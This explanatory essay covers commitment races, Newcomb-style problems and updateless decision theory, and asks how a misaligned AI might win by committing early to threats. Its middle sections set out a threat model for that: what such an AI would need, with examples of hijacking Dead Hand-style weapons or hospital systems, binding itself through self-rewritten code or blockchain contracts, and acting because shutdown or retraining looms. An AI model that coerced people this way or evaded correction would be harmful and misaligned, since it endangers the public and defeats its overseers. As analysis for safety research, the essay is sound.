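# Commitment races, misaligned AI and the Bomb problem: choosing how an AI should decide

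## What commitments, predictors and decision theories are

A commitment race is a contest in which each party gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. The idea comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It also overlaps with decision theory, the philosophical study of which choices are rational. Commitment races are relevant to AI because one program can sometimes read another's reasoning line by line, which people cannot do to each other.

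Suppose two AI systems must divide 100 hours on a supercomputer. Each names the number of hours it wants. If the demands total 100 or less, each system gets what it asked for; otherwise, neither gets anything. Each can analyse the other's program before it answers. The second AI finds that the first will demand 90 hours whatever happens, because last week it rewrote its own code to remove every other option. The second does better by asking for 10 hours and getting them than by asking for more and leaving both with nothing. But the first AI may have committed itself to 90 only because it predicted that the second would settle for 10. If so, a second AI that was sure to refuse might never have faced the demand. How should its designers have built it to decide?

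The question is most pressing if the first AI is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with the ones its designers intended. For example, an AI built to search for medicines would be misaligned if it ended up hoarding computing power for its own sake, however well it reasoned.

### Commitment and credibility

A commitment binds an agent to a future action, even if taking that action later goes against the agent's interests. People often bind themselves by changing the consequences of a later choice. In the forum post *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) gives the example of someone who wants to make sure they will pay $100 when a certain request comes. They sign a contract with a third party under which refusing costs them $1,000, so paying becomes the cheaper option. An AI might not need a contract because, as Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *The Commitment Races problem*,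 it could just alter its code.

A commitment influences other people only if it is credible, meaning that they have good reason to believe the party will keep it. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a threat. Alice tells Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her, and Bob then steals something small. Carrying out the threat would now take time and effort and gain Alice nothing, so according to standard game theory she should let it go. Bob can work this out before he steals, so the threat doesn't deter him. If Alice had been the sort of person who follows through, and Bob had known it, he would not have stolen from her.

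Chicken is a simple game that often comes up in discussions of commitment. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each must either swerve or go straight. Each driver would most like to go straight while the other swerves, followed by both swerving, then swerving alone, and finally a crash. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window has committed to going straight, and the commitment is credible if the other driver sees her do it.

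In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a split of a sum, say $10. If the responder accepts, each takes the proposed share. If the responder rejects, both get nothing, and there is no second round. The rules of this game determine who goes first, but no such rules apply on the supercomputer, where the first AI has in effect made itself the proposer.

### Newcomb's problem

An AI that can analyse another agent's program is a predictor, meaning an agent that forecasts another's choice and acts on the forecast before the other has chosen. Philosophers have argued about predictors since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) states the problem with the usual sums. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only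 box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already set up the boxes and left. She put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and otherwise left it empty.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the best effects, counting only what the act causes. Its choice today cannot cause yesterday's prediction, so it assigns some probability *p* to box B being full and holds *p* fixed while it compares its options. Taking only box B is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this argument too, so the agent usually finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000.

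Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent picks the act it would be most glad to learn it had performed. An EDT agent one-boxes because one-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full, which gives it an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is strong evidence that the box is empty, so its expected value is only 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose in place of both, treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. They give the example of two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so when an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, it also imagines that the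 predictor foresaw this and probably left the box empty. It calculates the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and so one-boxes.

FDT and EDT disagree when an act is a sign of something that does not depend on the agent's decision. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is clean and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying means that there are no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites, and a homeowner who is sure to refuse gets no such letter when her house is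 clean.

Defenders of two-boxing say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational person can't be blamed for finding the box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor looks only at what an agent will do, not at how it reasons, so any agent can earn the million by predictably taking one box. They concede a gap in FDT, which requires an agent to know what else would differ if its decision function gave another output. Nobody has a general method for working that out. The answer is obvious for a perfect copy of the agent, but it may not be for a rival program that only partly resembles it.

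### When both boxes are transparent

In a second version of the problem, box B is also transparent. The predictor fills it if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave box A behind. If the agent sees the million and follows CDT, it takes both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An EDT agent now does the same, because it can see what is in box B and its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. An FDT agent still leaves the $1,000.

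That answer is easier to follow as a choice between policies. A policy assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. The agent here might see a full box B or an empty one, so there are four policies. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the policies have the following expected winnings.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | $990,010 |
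| Take B only | Take B only | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | $10,010 |

These figures are based on the agent's prior, the probabilities it holds before making an observation, which here means before it looks at the boxes. They depend almost entirely on the first column, because what the agent would do with a full box largely determines whether it will see one.

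The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, maintains that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. He grants that nearly all the people who irrationally take one box end up with a million, while most of those who take two leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT and EDT agents, if warned in time, would both commit themselves to one-boxing, and that an EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold so as not to see into box B. They also compare the case to a traveller dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at spotting lies will take her to the city only if she will really pay $1,000 on arrival. Many people think that she should pay, though by then she is safe, and the structure is the same as that of the transparent boxes. Commitment also seems to motivate many one-boxers outside the profession.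 Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers among his undergraduates used EDT's reasoning, and that many of them accepted, after some discussion, that their argument also favoured one-boxing with transparent boxes.

Both camps accept the arithmetic. They disagree about whether to judge the choice from the agent's current position, when it can see the million dollars, or from before the predictor made her prediction.

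### Updateful and updateless agents

An updateful agent picks the best act given everything it now knows. CDT and EDT agents, as usually described, are updateful. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior, whatever it has learned since. Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes this the rule for rational choice. Wei Dai (2009) first set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The world is like a large program that runs this algorithm at various points, some of which may be inside a predictor. The algorithm's choice of output for a given input determines what happens at all of these points.

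With *V* for the value of the outcome, *x* for what the agent has observed and *a* for an act, the four theories maximise different expected values:

- EDT: E[*V* | *x*, *a*], the value to expect on learning of both the observation and the act.
- CDT: E[*V* | *x*, do(*a*)], where "do" means that the agent imagines setting the act by hand and changes only what the act causes.
- FDT: E[*V* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)], where the agent imagines changing the output of its decision function for input *x*, along with everything that depends on that output.
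- UDT: E[*V* | π], where π is a whole policy and the expectation comes from the prior.

Dai's first version of UDT chose acts one at a time, and he later changed it to choose whole policies. The LessWrong wiki explains the change with an example. Someone shows an agent the result of a coin flip and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently after the other result. An agent that considers each result separately may settle on $10 if it expects that it would have done the same after the other result, while an agent that picks one policy for both results takes $20. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a form of FDT that chooses policies. FDT and UDT give the same advice in both versions of Newcomb's problem and in the case that follows.

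Nesov devised that case, counterfactual mugging, to show how much an agent may have to give up to follow an updateless policy. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains all this for the first time and asks for the $100. The agent will never receive the $10,000 or meet Omega again.

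An updateless agent pays. CDT and EDT agents keep the $100, even though both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. A CDT agent would agree only before Omega examines it, because after that a promise can no longer cause a favourable prediction. An EDT agent would agree at any time until it learns how the coin fell. The Bomb problem involves the same conflict between planning in advance and deciding with what the agent now knows, but the stakes are much higher, because the best plan in advance can require an act that the agent knows will be terrible.

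Whether paying is the best policy depends on the agent's prior. A reader of Nesov's post invented a rival to Omega, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. Let *q* be the probability that the agent meets No-mega, and 1 − *q* the probability that it meets Omega. A policy of paying is then worth (1 − *q*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *q* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *q* is below about one third. Somebody has to give an updateless agent its prior, or decide how it gets one, and the agent will keep acting on that prior even after it sees evidence against it.

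### Logical time

In all these cases the predictor acts before the agent in clock time, yet her forecast depends on what the agent will choose. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Abram Demski, 2018) describes this using logical time, the order in which agents work out facts about one another by reasoning, which need not match clock time. Demski's first example is a chess player who thinks of moving a bishop, plays out the game in her head, sees that she would lose and makes another move. The real game comes logically later than the imagined one because it depends on how the imagined one went. Demski means logical time as an informal aid to thought and warns against taking it too seriously.

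Two short programs show how order by the clock can differ from order in logical time. The program First always demands 90 hours. The program Second runs a copy of First, subtracts its answer from 100 and demands the rest. If an engineer starts Second on Monday and First on Wednesday, Second demands 10 hours on Monday, before First has made its demand. Second moves earlier by the clock, but First moves earlier in logical time, because Second's demand depends on First's and nothing in First depends on Second. If First demanded 40, Second would demand 60. If Newcomb's predictor works by simulating the agent, her forecast likewise comes before the agent's choice by the clock and after it in logical time.

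If First also tried to simulate Second, each program would start a copy of the other, and so on, and neither would ever reach an answer. A program can avoid this loop by using a method that takes less computation than a full simulation, such as forecasting from how similar programs behaved in similar situations, though Demski notes that it then runs some risk of being wrong. It can also run without examining the other program. Demski observes that agents who try to predict each other are competing to be later in logical time, but that in a game like Chicken a player in a sense wants to be earlier.

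## How an early commitment wins, and whether a misaligned AI could make one

The first AI on the supercomputer gets its 90 hours because the second AI learns of the demand while still free to choose a response. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that agents who would give way like this would, once they understood their position, hurry to commit before their rivals did, perhaps before they had thought enough to commit to anything sensible.

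### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, a word he uses more narrowly than most philosophers do. They choose acts only for their expected consequences, regardless of how their present options came about. When such an agent meets a mugger, she compares losing her wallet with being stabbed and hands over the wallet. She gives no weight to the mugger having created the choice on purpose.

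An agent of this kind will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, because the threat then has good consequences. Once someone has made a credible threat against it, it gives in, because that has better consequences than resisting. Kokotajlo therefore calls such agents both bullies and cowards.

Reputation usually limits this. Even a consequentialist child may refuse to hand over his lunch money if he expects that paying will bring the bully back every day. But the stakes of one encounter can be so high, or the effect on reputation so small, that the victim gives in anyway. Kokotajlo thinks that early commitment can win even when the same players meet many times. He cites the folk theorem from game theory, which implies that many different divisions of the gains can persist in a repeated game, as long as each player expects the other to punish any departure. The theorem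 doesn't determine which division the players will end up with, so a player who has visibly committed to punishing every departure from her favourite may be able to secure it.

Between two consequentialists, the one that commits first can largely control the other. Potential victims of threats also have a reason to commit early, because threatening a victim that has already committed to never giving in gains nothing.

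"First" here means first in logical time, which depends on whether an agent already knows about a rival's commitment when it makes its own. Suppose an AI built in 2030 predicts that another company's AI, switched on in 2035, will demand 90% of some resource. If the 2030 AI has not yet settled its own policy, it will plan to accept the other 10%, so the later AI wins even though it does not exist yet.

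An agent that thinks for longer will choose better commitments, but it will also discover what other agents have committed to, and a consequentialist gives in to those commitments. The agents would all do better if they all thought for longer, but each gains by stopping slightly sooner than the rest. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes a pot of money grow, or taking most of the pot, which ends the game. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would rather take the pot one turn before the other does, so players who reason backward from the last turn take it on the first.

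An agent can also make many commitments at once by becoming updateless, which ties it to the prior it has at that moment. If other agents can follow its thoughts, it cannot bluff and then keep thinking, so it is under pressure to make real commitments early.

In Kokotajlo's main example of how this could end badly, two AIs each resolve early on to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it means demanding more than you would get under the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

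The two standards can recommend very different splits. Suppose AI A could use all 100 hours on the supercomputer, while AI B has work for only 50. The Nash solution gives each 50 hours, because that split makes the product of their hours as large as possible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 66⅔ hours and B 33⅓, which is two thirds of what each could use. If A has committed to the second standard and B to the first, they have claimed 116⅔ hours between them, and each regards the other as a bully.

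Kokotajlo does not say that wars like this are the default outcome. He introduced his claims as strong but weakly held, and ended unsure whether the problem was big. In September 2020 he added a note ranking the problem among the most important things to think about.

### Older versions of the idea

Kokotajlo originally dated the problem to 2016 or earlier, but changed this to 2009 after Wei Dai found older discussions. Parts of it are older still. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) analysed how a negotiator can gain by giving up options. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a world in which nobody can hide their dispositions and nobody knowingly acts against their own interests. One person could become a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. If he then threatened to stop cooperating unless he got the largest share,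 the others would give it to him.

The 2009 discussions added AI. Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky considered programs that could read and simulate one another, and found they could no longer say which program moved first. Yudkowsky called this an open problem. He remarked that if both players want to be logically first, probably neither will be, and that the discussion was getting close to the tactic of throwing the steering wheel out of the window in Chicken.

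### When it pays to commit blind

An agent commits blind if it commits before knowing what its rival has done. Whether this benefits the agent depends on how many rivals have already committed. The table gives the payoffs for Chicken, with the agent's payoff first.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent goes straight | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose a share *p* of possible rivals have already committed to going straight. Before choosing, the others check whether the agent has committed, and they swerve either way.

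If the agent commits blind, it gets 4 against a rival that has not committed and −10 against one that has. Its expected payoff is 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the rival having already committed. If it waits and looks, it always swerves, which gets it 3 against an uncommitted rival and 1 against a committed one, for an expected payoff of 3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 3 − 2*p*. Committing blind is better only if 4 − 14*p* is more than 3 − 2*p*, which means that *p* must be below 1/12, or about 8%.

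The agent can accept more risk if a crash is less bad for it. If a crash is worth −1 instead of −10, committing is worth 4 − 5*p*, and the limit rises to 1/3. In general, if a crash is worth *c*, the limit is 1/(2 − *c*).

A misaligned AI might well have little to lose from a ruinous fight if its developers are about to shut it down or retrain it, whereas a government or a company would lose a lot. Suppose both sides believe that 20% of their rivals have already committed. An AI with a crash payoff of −1 expects 3 from committing and 2.6 from waiting, so it commits. An opponent with a crash payoff of −10 expects 1.2 from committing and 2.6 from waiting, so it waits, sees the commitment and swerves.

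Committing becomes less attractive as more agents do it. In a large population where every agent made this calculation, the share of committed agents would rise until committing had no further advantage. If the payoff from a crash is −10, one agent in 12 commits and one meeting in 144 ends in a crash. The average payoff is 2.83, slightly less than the 3 that everyone would get if nobody could commit. If the payoff from a crash is −1, a third of the agents commit, one meeting in nine ends in a crash, and the average payoff falls to 2.33. The milder crash leaves everyone worse off because it deters fewer agents from committing.

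These calculations treat *p* as a fixed fact about the world, as a CDT agent would. That is a mistake if the rivals reason the same way as the agent. If an agent meets an exact copy of itself, both will commit or neither will, so the agent is choosing between −10 (both commit) and 3 (neither does). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long review of how AI systems could go wrong together, mentions this as a reason why similar AI agents might avoid aggression towards each other. It offers less protection against an AI that knows it is unlike its victims.

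### What a misaligned AI would need

To win by committing early, a misaligned AI would need:

- a commitment that others can verify;
- a victim that learns of the commitment before it has fixed its own policy;
- a victim that then makes the best of the situation by giving in;
- enough power to harm the victim.

An AI that fails on any one of these gets nothing from its commitment, and may get a crash.

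### Verifying the commitment

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". An AI system could commit to erasing private information after using it, which no person can do, and this would make people more willing to trust it. The same ability would make its threats believable. They give the example of ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's data and demand money. Victims have more reason to pay if the criminals can credibly commit to restoring the data. They also warn of AI-controlled weapons that enforce complicated demands, and cite Kokotajlo on the danger that several parties might rush into incompatible commitments.

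An AI can bind itself much more easily than it can prove that it has done so. The programs First and Second could read each other because they were a few lines long, but a modern AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read like this. According to Hammond and colleagues, agents that understand each other's code had found no practical applications by 2025, and agents with the power to commit were not yet widespread. The code may also leave something out. One reader of Kokotajlo's post pointed out that an AI could throw away its steering wheel after arranging for an accomplice to fit a new one at the last minute. A victim that suspects such a trick has less reason to swerve.

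But an AI doesn't have to let others inspect its mind if it can bind itself with something simpler, such as a short program on a blockchain that will move money and that anyone can read. *Schelling Points, TCRs, and Commitment Strategies*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes what looks like a real case. In a token-curated registry, people who hold a digital token vote on what to include in a list. The founder of SpankChain appeared to use a commitment strategy to help get his company onto one. According to the post, this costs nothing in theory, because a commitment that works never has to be carried out.

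Military machinery can also make a commitment credible. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Hammond and colleagues use it to illustrate how dangerous a credible commitment can be, since there would have been little chance of stopping it once it was triggered. They also point out that some threats are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives governments a reason to hand the decision to a machine. Leaving a human in charge may not help much. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted it. A misaligned AI that got control of a system like these could make its threats credible just by showing that nobody could call the system off, without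 proving anything about its own reasoning.

### Being predictable, and the advantage of simple minds

A commitment can influence a victim only if the victim knows about it and has not already committed. A misaligned AI would therefore have to commit early and be easy to predict. Simple minds are good at both, which puzzled Dai and Yudkowsky in 2009.

Dai suggested that logical order depends on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B cannot simulate A, then B moves first, like the program First. In Chicken, B can decide to go straight whatever happens. A foresees this and swerves, so B wins because A can predict it, even though A is the more capable of the two.

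In an example from Dai, Omega has built two AIs that use timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, and asks the reader to design a third player, whose code the two AIs can read. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, without telling them whom they are facing. They get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing. If the reader submits a CDT agent, Omega's AIs know that it will defect. They still cooperate, because half the time they will be facing each other, so they expect 2.5 from cooperating and only 1 from defecting. The CDT agent therefore gets 6 when it plays, while a timeless agent in its place would have cooperated and got 5.

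Yudkowsky resisted the idea of stupid winners, holding that extra computing power should never harm a rational agent. One argument for this is that the agent can always leave some of it unused. Dai replied that this may not work, because opponents who reason the same way may also use less, and an opponent that cannot simulate the agent may not trust that it has limited itself. Game theorists have found a similar effect among players with limited memory. In some repeated games, a player can gain from being the more limited one, which Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet called "the tyranny of the weak".

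Being simple enough to predict helps a player only when the other side would rather adapt than fight. In rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player loses every round, and in a war it is better to know the enemy's plans than to have the enemy know yours.

This makes it harder for a very intelligent AI to win against people in this way. If it thinks far better than its overseers, it can predict them but they cannot predict it, so by Dai's rule they move first. It could not count on them to discover its commitments by studying how it reasons, so it would have to announce its demand and prove that it could not back down. A cruder AI is better placed to make a *logical precommitment*, which is a commitment fixed by how an agent reasons. Others can discover such a commitment by analysing or simulating the agent, without any message. A crude AI's most likely victim would be a cleverer AI on the designers'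 side, which could read the crude AI's program and conclude that it should surrender.

### A victim that gives in

A victim that learns of the demand in time may still refuse it. Yudkowsky thinks that sane agents would, and that commitment races happen only among agents that act foolishly when they meet a rival that seems committed. Kokotajlo agrees that agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle such cases well, but he worries that people may build something else. An engineer who asks experts for an account of rationality will hear about CDT, EDT and standard game theory, all of which Kokotajlo counts as consequentialist in his narrow sense. That kind of reasoning also works well for an agent that acts alone, so an AI might pick it up early and keep it. But he expects that most real agents will have learned some defences against exploitation, as people have, and will not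 start out as pure consequentialists unless someone builds them that way.

A few stubborn agents are enough to make committing worse than waiting. In Chicken with a crash payoff of −10, suppose that no rival has committed in advance, but a share *r* of them would rather crash than swerve for a driver who has thrown away her wheel. They still swerve for anyone who has not. Committing then has an expected payoff of 4 − 14*r* and waiting has a payoff of 3, so committing is better only if *r* is below 1/14, or about 7%. For an AI with a crash payoff of −1, the limit rises to 1/5, so an AI with little to lose is again harder to deter.

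Kokotajlo gives several reasons not to be reassured by the fact that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare in most human societies today. An AI can bind itself more easily than a person can, and may also find it easier to convince others that it has done so. Some AIs will be harder to retaliate against. Some may care less about their reputation, for instance because they do not expect to meet other powerful agents who would take advantage of weakness. People also do threaten and fight one another, especially where there is no government.

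Dai went further and doubted that people are good at resisting threats, since governments, for example, often negotiate with terrorists. Kokotajlo replied that society mostly works anyway. He said most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, but kidnapping is not a major problem because governments suppress it. If he is right, people are safe from kidnappers more because of the police than because they would refuse to pay, and a misaligned AI beyond the reach of any authority would be threatening people who are used to relying on that protection.

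### Power to do harm

A victim has no reason to give up more than the threatened harm would take from them. If an AI can do $1 million of damage to a company, the company has no reason to pay more than $1 million to prevent it. A reader of Kokotajlo's post argued from this that commitment matters much less than raw power, including intelligence. A weak AI can extort very little, while a strong one can extort a lot but hardly needs to, because it can get what it wants without the victim's help. On this view, blackmail matters only if the parties are similarly strong or if destroying things is much easier than creating them. The reader thought both were unlikely.

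Kokotajlo conceded part of this, agreeing that bargaining might not matter much on Earth if a single AI became far stronger than everyone else there. He maintained that agents able to commit would still be under pressure to do so early, while they knew less, and that together they would take more risk than was good for them. His argument shows that races could happen, but not that a misaligned AI would gain much by winning one.

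The reader's second exception looks more important than the reader allowed. Destroying something is often easier than creating it. Someone who could never build a hospital can still lock up its records, and a missile can ruin in a minute what took decades to build. An AI that had broken into hospital or missile systems might be too weak to take over anything but still able to do enormous harm. An AI in that position would have the most use for a commitment.

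### The case that superintelligences would avoid the race

Some people reply that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to make a disastrous commitment. Kokotajlo answers that an AI has an incentive to commit as soon as possible, so it may do so while it is still less wise than the people raising this objection. Others suggest that an AI that fell for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many similar arguments that it could not hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes they are right but would not count on it.

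*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, makes the optimistic case in more detail ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). It begins with a story set in 2050, in which people with a friendly superintelligence simulate how history might have gone. In one simulation they find a superintelligence that wants only paperclips. It knows that someone may be simulating it, and it threatens to simulate them in return one day and torture them if they have not made enough paperclips. The people check its code, find that the threat is real and start making paperclips. According to the post, their mistake was looking at the simulation before committing to ignore threats.

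According to the post, the agents need not have hurried. An agent has to commit before it reads what others have committed to, and before its own thinking becomes too long for any other agent to simulate. Both deadlines leave plenty of time to think. Two careful agents will then commit without having seen each other's demands, so the remaining danger is that the demands will be incompatible.

The author proposes making the punishment proportionate in that case. Two agents are dividing a pie, and each has committed to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If *x* is the percentage that each keeps in the end, then *x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*), so *x* = 47. Each agent ends up 3 points below an even split, which is a small loss compared with a war. The second round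 of punishment is meant to deter greed. Without it, an agent would lose nothing by demanding 70%. A timid opponent would let it have 70%, and a firm one would cut it back to 49%, which is as much as a modest demand would have got it.

The rule wastes little of the pie only if the demands add up to little more than 100%. If each agent demands (50 + *d*)%, the same calculation leaves each with (50 − 3*d*)%. When both demand 60%, they keep 20% each, and when both demand about 67%, they destroy the whole pie. The author relies on superintelligences to guess each other's demands to within a few percentage points.

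A harder case is an agent so simple that it resembles a rock with an ultimatum written on it. Nobody can negotiate with a rock or deter it, so it seems best to give in. But then any agent that can turn itself into a rock will win. The post's answer is that real rocks have no power. A mindless thing that does have power got it from some more intelligent being, and others are really dealing with that being. In one reader's more precise version, an agent that refuses a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to make the rock. If clever agents often used rocks this way, everyone would learn to suspect rocks, and the trick would stop working.

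This is a good answer to a schemer who builds a stubborn machine on purpose, but it is weaker against a misaligned AI that became stubborn by accident during training. The AI's developers neither chose nor wanted to make an unfair demand, so refusing it doesn't punish anyone for deciding to make one, and the AI still carries out its threat.

The author soon lost confidence. On April 13 the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might imagine its rival accurately enough to feel its threats without meaning to simulate it. On April 16 the author described an objection as potentially fatal. Suppose an agent refuses all rocks except those that became rocks before they could have known about this exception. The exception seems to have no downside. It saves the agent from a crash when it meets such a rock, and it cannot encourage anyone to become one, because it excludes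 everyone who knew of it. Every sensible agent would therefore want to add it. But then an agent can succeed by turning itself into a rock, provided it does so without first working out whether this will succeed.

The author thought the reader's account might survive this objection. A clever agent's decision may be built from simpler parts, and even a much simpler mind might be able to imagine some of those parts and let them influence it before it commits. Nobody has shown that minds this simple would be influenced. The author still defended the rule for dividing the pie as a way to stop a small overlap between two commitments from causing a disaster.

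## Why an AI that never commits can still lose

Committing early can end in a crash, so a cautious designer might build an AI that never commits and always does what is best given what it knows at the time. Such an AI is updateful and reasons like Kokotajlo's consequentialists. Although it keeps its options open, anyone who knows its rule can predict which one it will choose.

### How a rival uses the rule

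In Chicken, with the same payoffs as before, suppose the AI faces a rival that has committed to going straight. The AI gets 1 if it swerves and −10 if it goes straight, so it swerves. If the rival had committed to swerving, the AI would go straight. A rival that has read the AI's program can therefore get 4 by committing to go straight, or 1 by committing to swerve. It commits to going straight, and the AI gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had swerved. In the ultimatum game, a proposer dealing in whole dollars can offer this AI $1 out of $10, and the AI will accept because $1 is better than nothing.

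A commitment is usually a gamble, because the other side may refuse to yield. A rival avoids that risk if it knows the AI will always make the best of its situation. One reader of Kokotajlo's post called commitment just another term for predictable behaviour. In that loose sense, the designers committed the AI to giving in when they chose its decision rule. In the stricter sense used here, nothing binds the AI, but it will never see a reason not to give in, and the rival can count on that.

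Knowing more doesn't help the AI, just as simulating its opponent didn't help the cleverer player in Dai's example. Another reader thought the real race was for knowledge and the better-informed agent would usually win. Kokotajlo answered that if an ignorant agent commits to war unless it gets its way, a better-informed agent that always chooses the best response to its situation will give in. In *The Commitment Races problem*, he also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have made any commitment credible. Parents who followed the AI's rule would have given her the candy every time.

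One-boxing in Newcomb's problem doesn't protect an agent either. An EDT agent one-boxes only while box B is opaque. Once it sees that a rival has committed, it swerves, for the same reason it takes both boxes when both are transparent.

### Why the AI would want to change

Suppose the AI can rewrite its own code and expects to meet a rival tomorrow that will read the code first. If the AI keeps its rule of doing whatever has the best consequences, it will get a payoff of 1. If it rewrites itself to swerve only for a rival that swerves too, the rival will gain nothing by committing to go straight, and both can get 3. The rewrite has better consequences, so following the rule means giving it up. For this reason, Kokotajlo calls consequentialism a "repulsor", meaning that agents who understand commitment races will tend to move away from it.

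Parfit described a person in the same position. Two people share a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One has a bomb that could blow up the island and has become someone who always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. Killing him would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. The victim can escape by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats, since threatening such a person would only make things worse for the man with the bomb. Parfit thought this change was clearly in the victim's self-interest, even though a new threat would remain possible. He did not think this proved that ignoring threats is rational, because he held that it can be rational to make yourself believe something false about what is rational.

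Philosophers call a decision theory self-recommending if an agent using it to choose among decision theories would find that same theory acceptable. The AI's rule fails this test whenever the AI expects to meet rivals that can read it. Its designers could stop it from editing its code, but it might get the same result by building a second AI that is committed or by signing a contract. The designers would then have chosen only the AI's initial way of deciding, because the AI would choose the next one.

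An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) might still be vulnerable to some rivals after changing its own code. It would prepare to resist rivals that read its code after the change, but not a rival that had already read the old code and committed, because the change would come too late to influence that rival.

The AI would not always want to change how it decides. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Wei Dai, 2023) returns to the prisoner's dilemma in which a CDT agent hidden among timeless ones did better than a timeless agent would have in its place. That CDT agent had no reason to become more like the others, which Dai takes as one reason to doubt that UDT is a clear advance. A commenter thought this less serious, since any agent does well when others wrongly believe its choices match theirs. But the CDT agent's advantage depends on the others being unable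 to identify it, and an AI can't hide in this way if its rivals can read its code.

### Refusing to look

If the AI loses because it sees the rival's commitment, it might do better not to look. A reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested this, arguing that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. If a driver in Chicken wears a blindfold, the rival gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. The reader then added a laser scanner that tells the driver whether the other car has swerved. If both drivers have a blindfold and a scanner, they are playing the original game again, but supposedly with no reason to remove their wheels.

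Kokotajlo replied that the scanner restores the weakness. A driver who has one will swerve if she learns that the other car hasn't swerved, so she loses to a driver who wears only a blindfold and keeps going. The reader objected that a blindfolded driver can still swerve. She just has to act on what she believed beforehand, and not having a scanner helps her only if the other driver knows she doesn't have one.

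They then turned to agents that predict each other by simulation. The reader claimed that either agent can cut the connection by declining to simulate the other. Kokotajlo answered that this cuts it in only one direction, because the rival can still predict the agent that declines. He thought that refusing to simulate was much like making a commitment, because the agent binds itself to act on its prior and hopes that the rival will notice and adapt.

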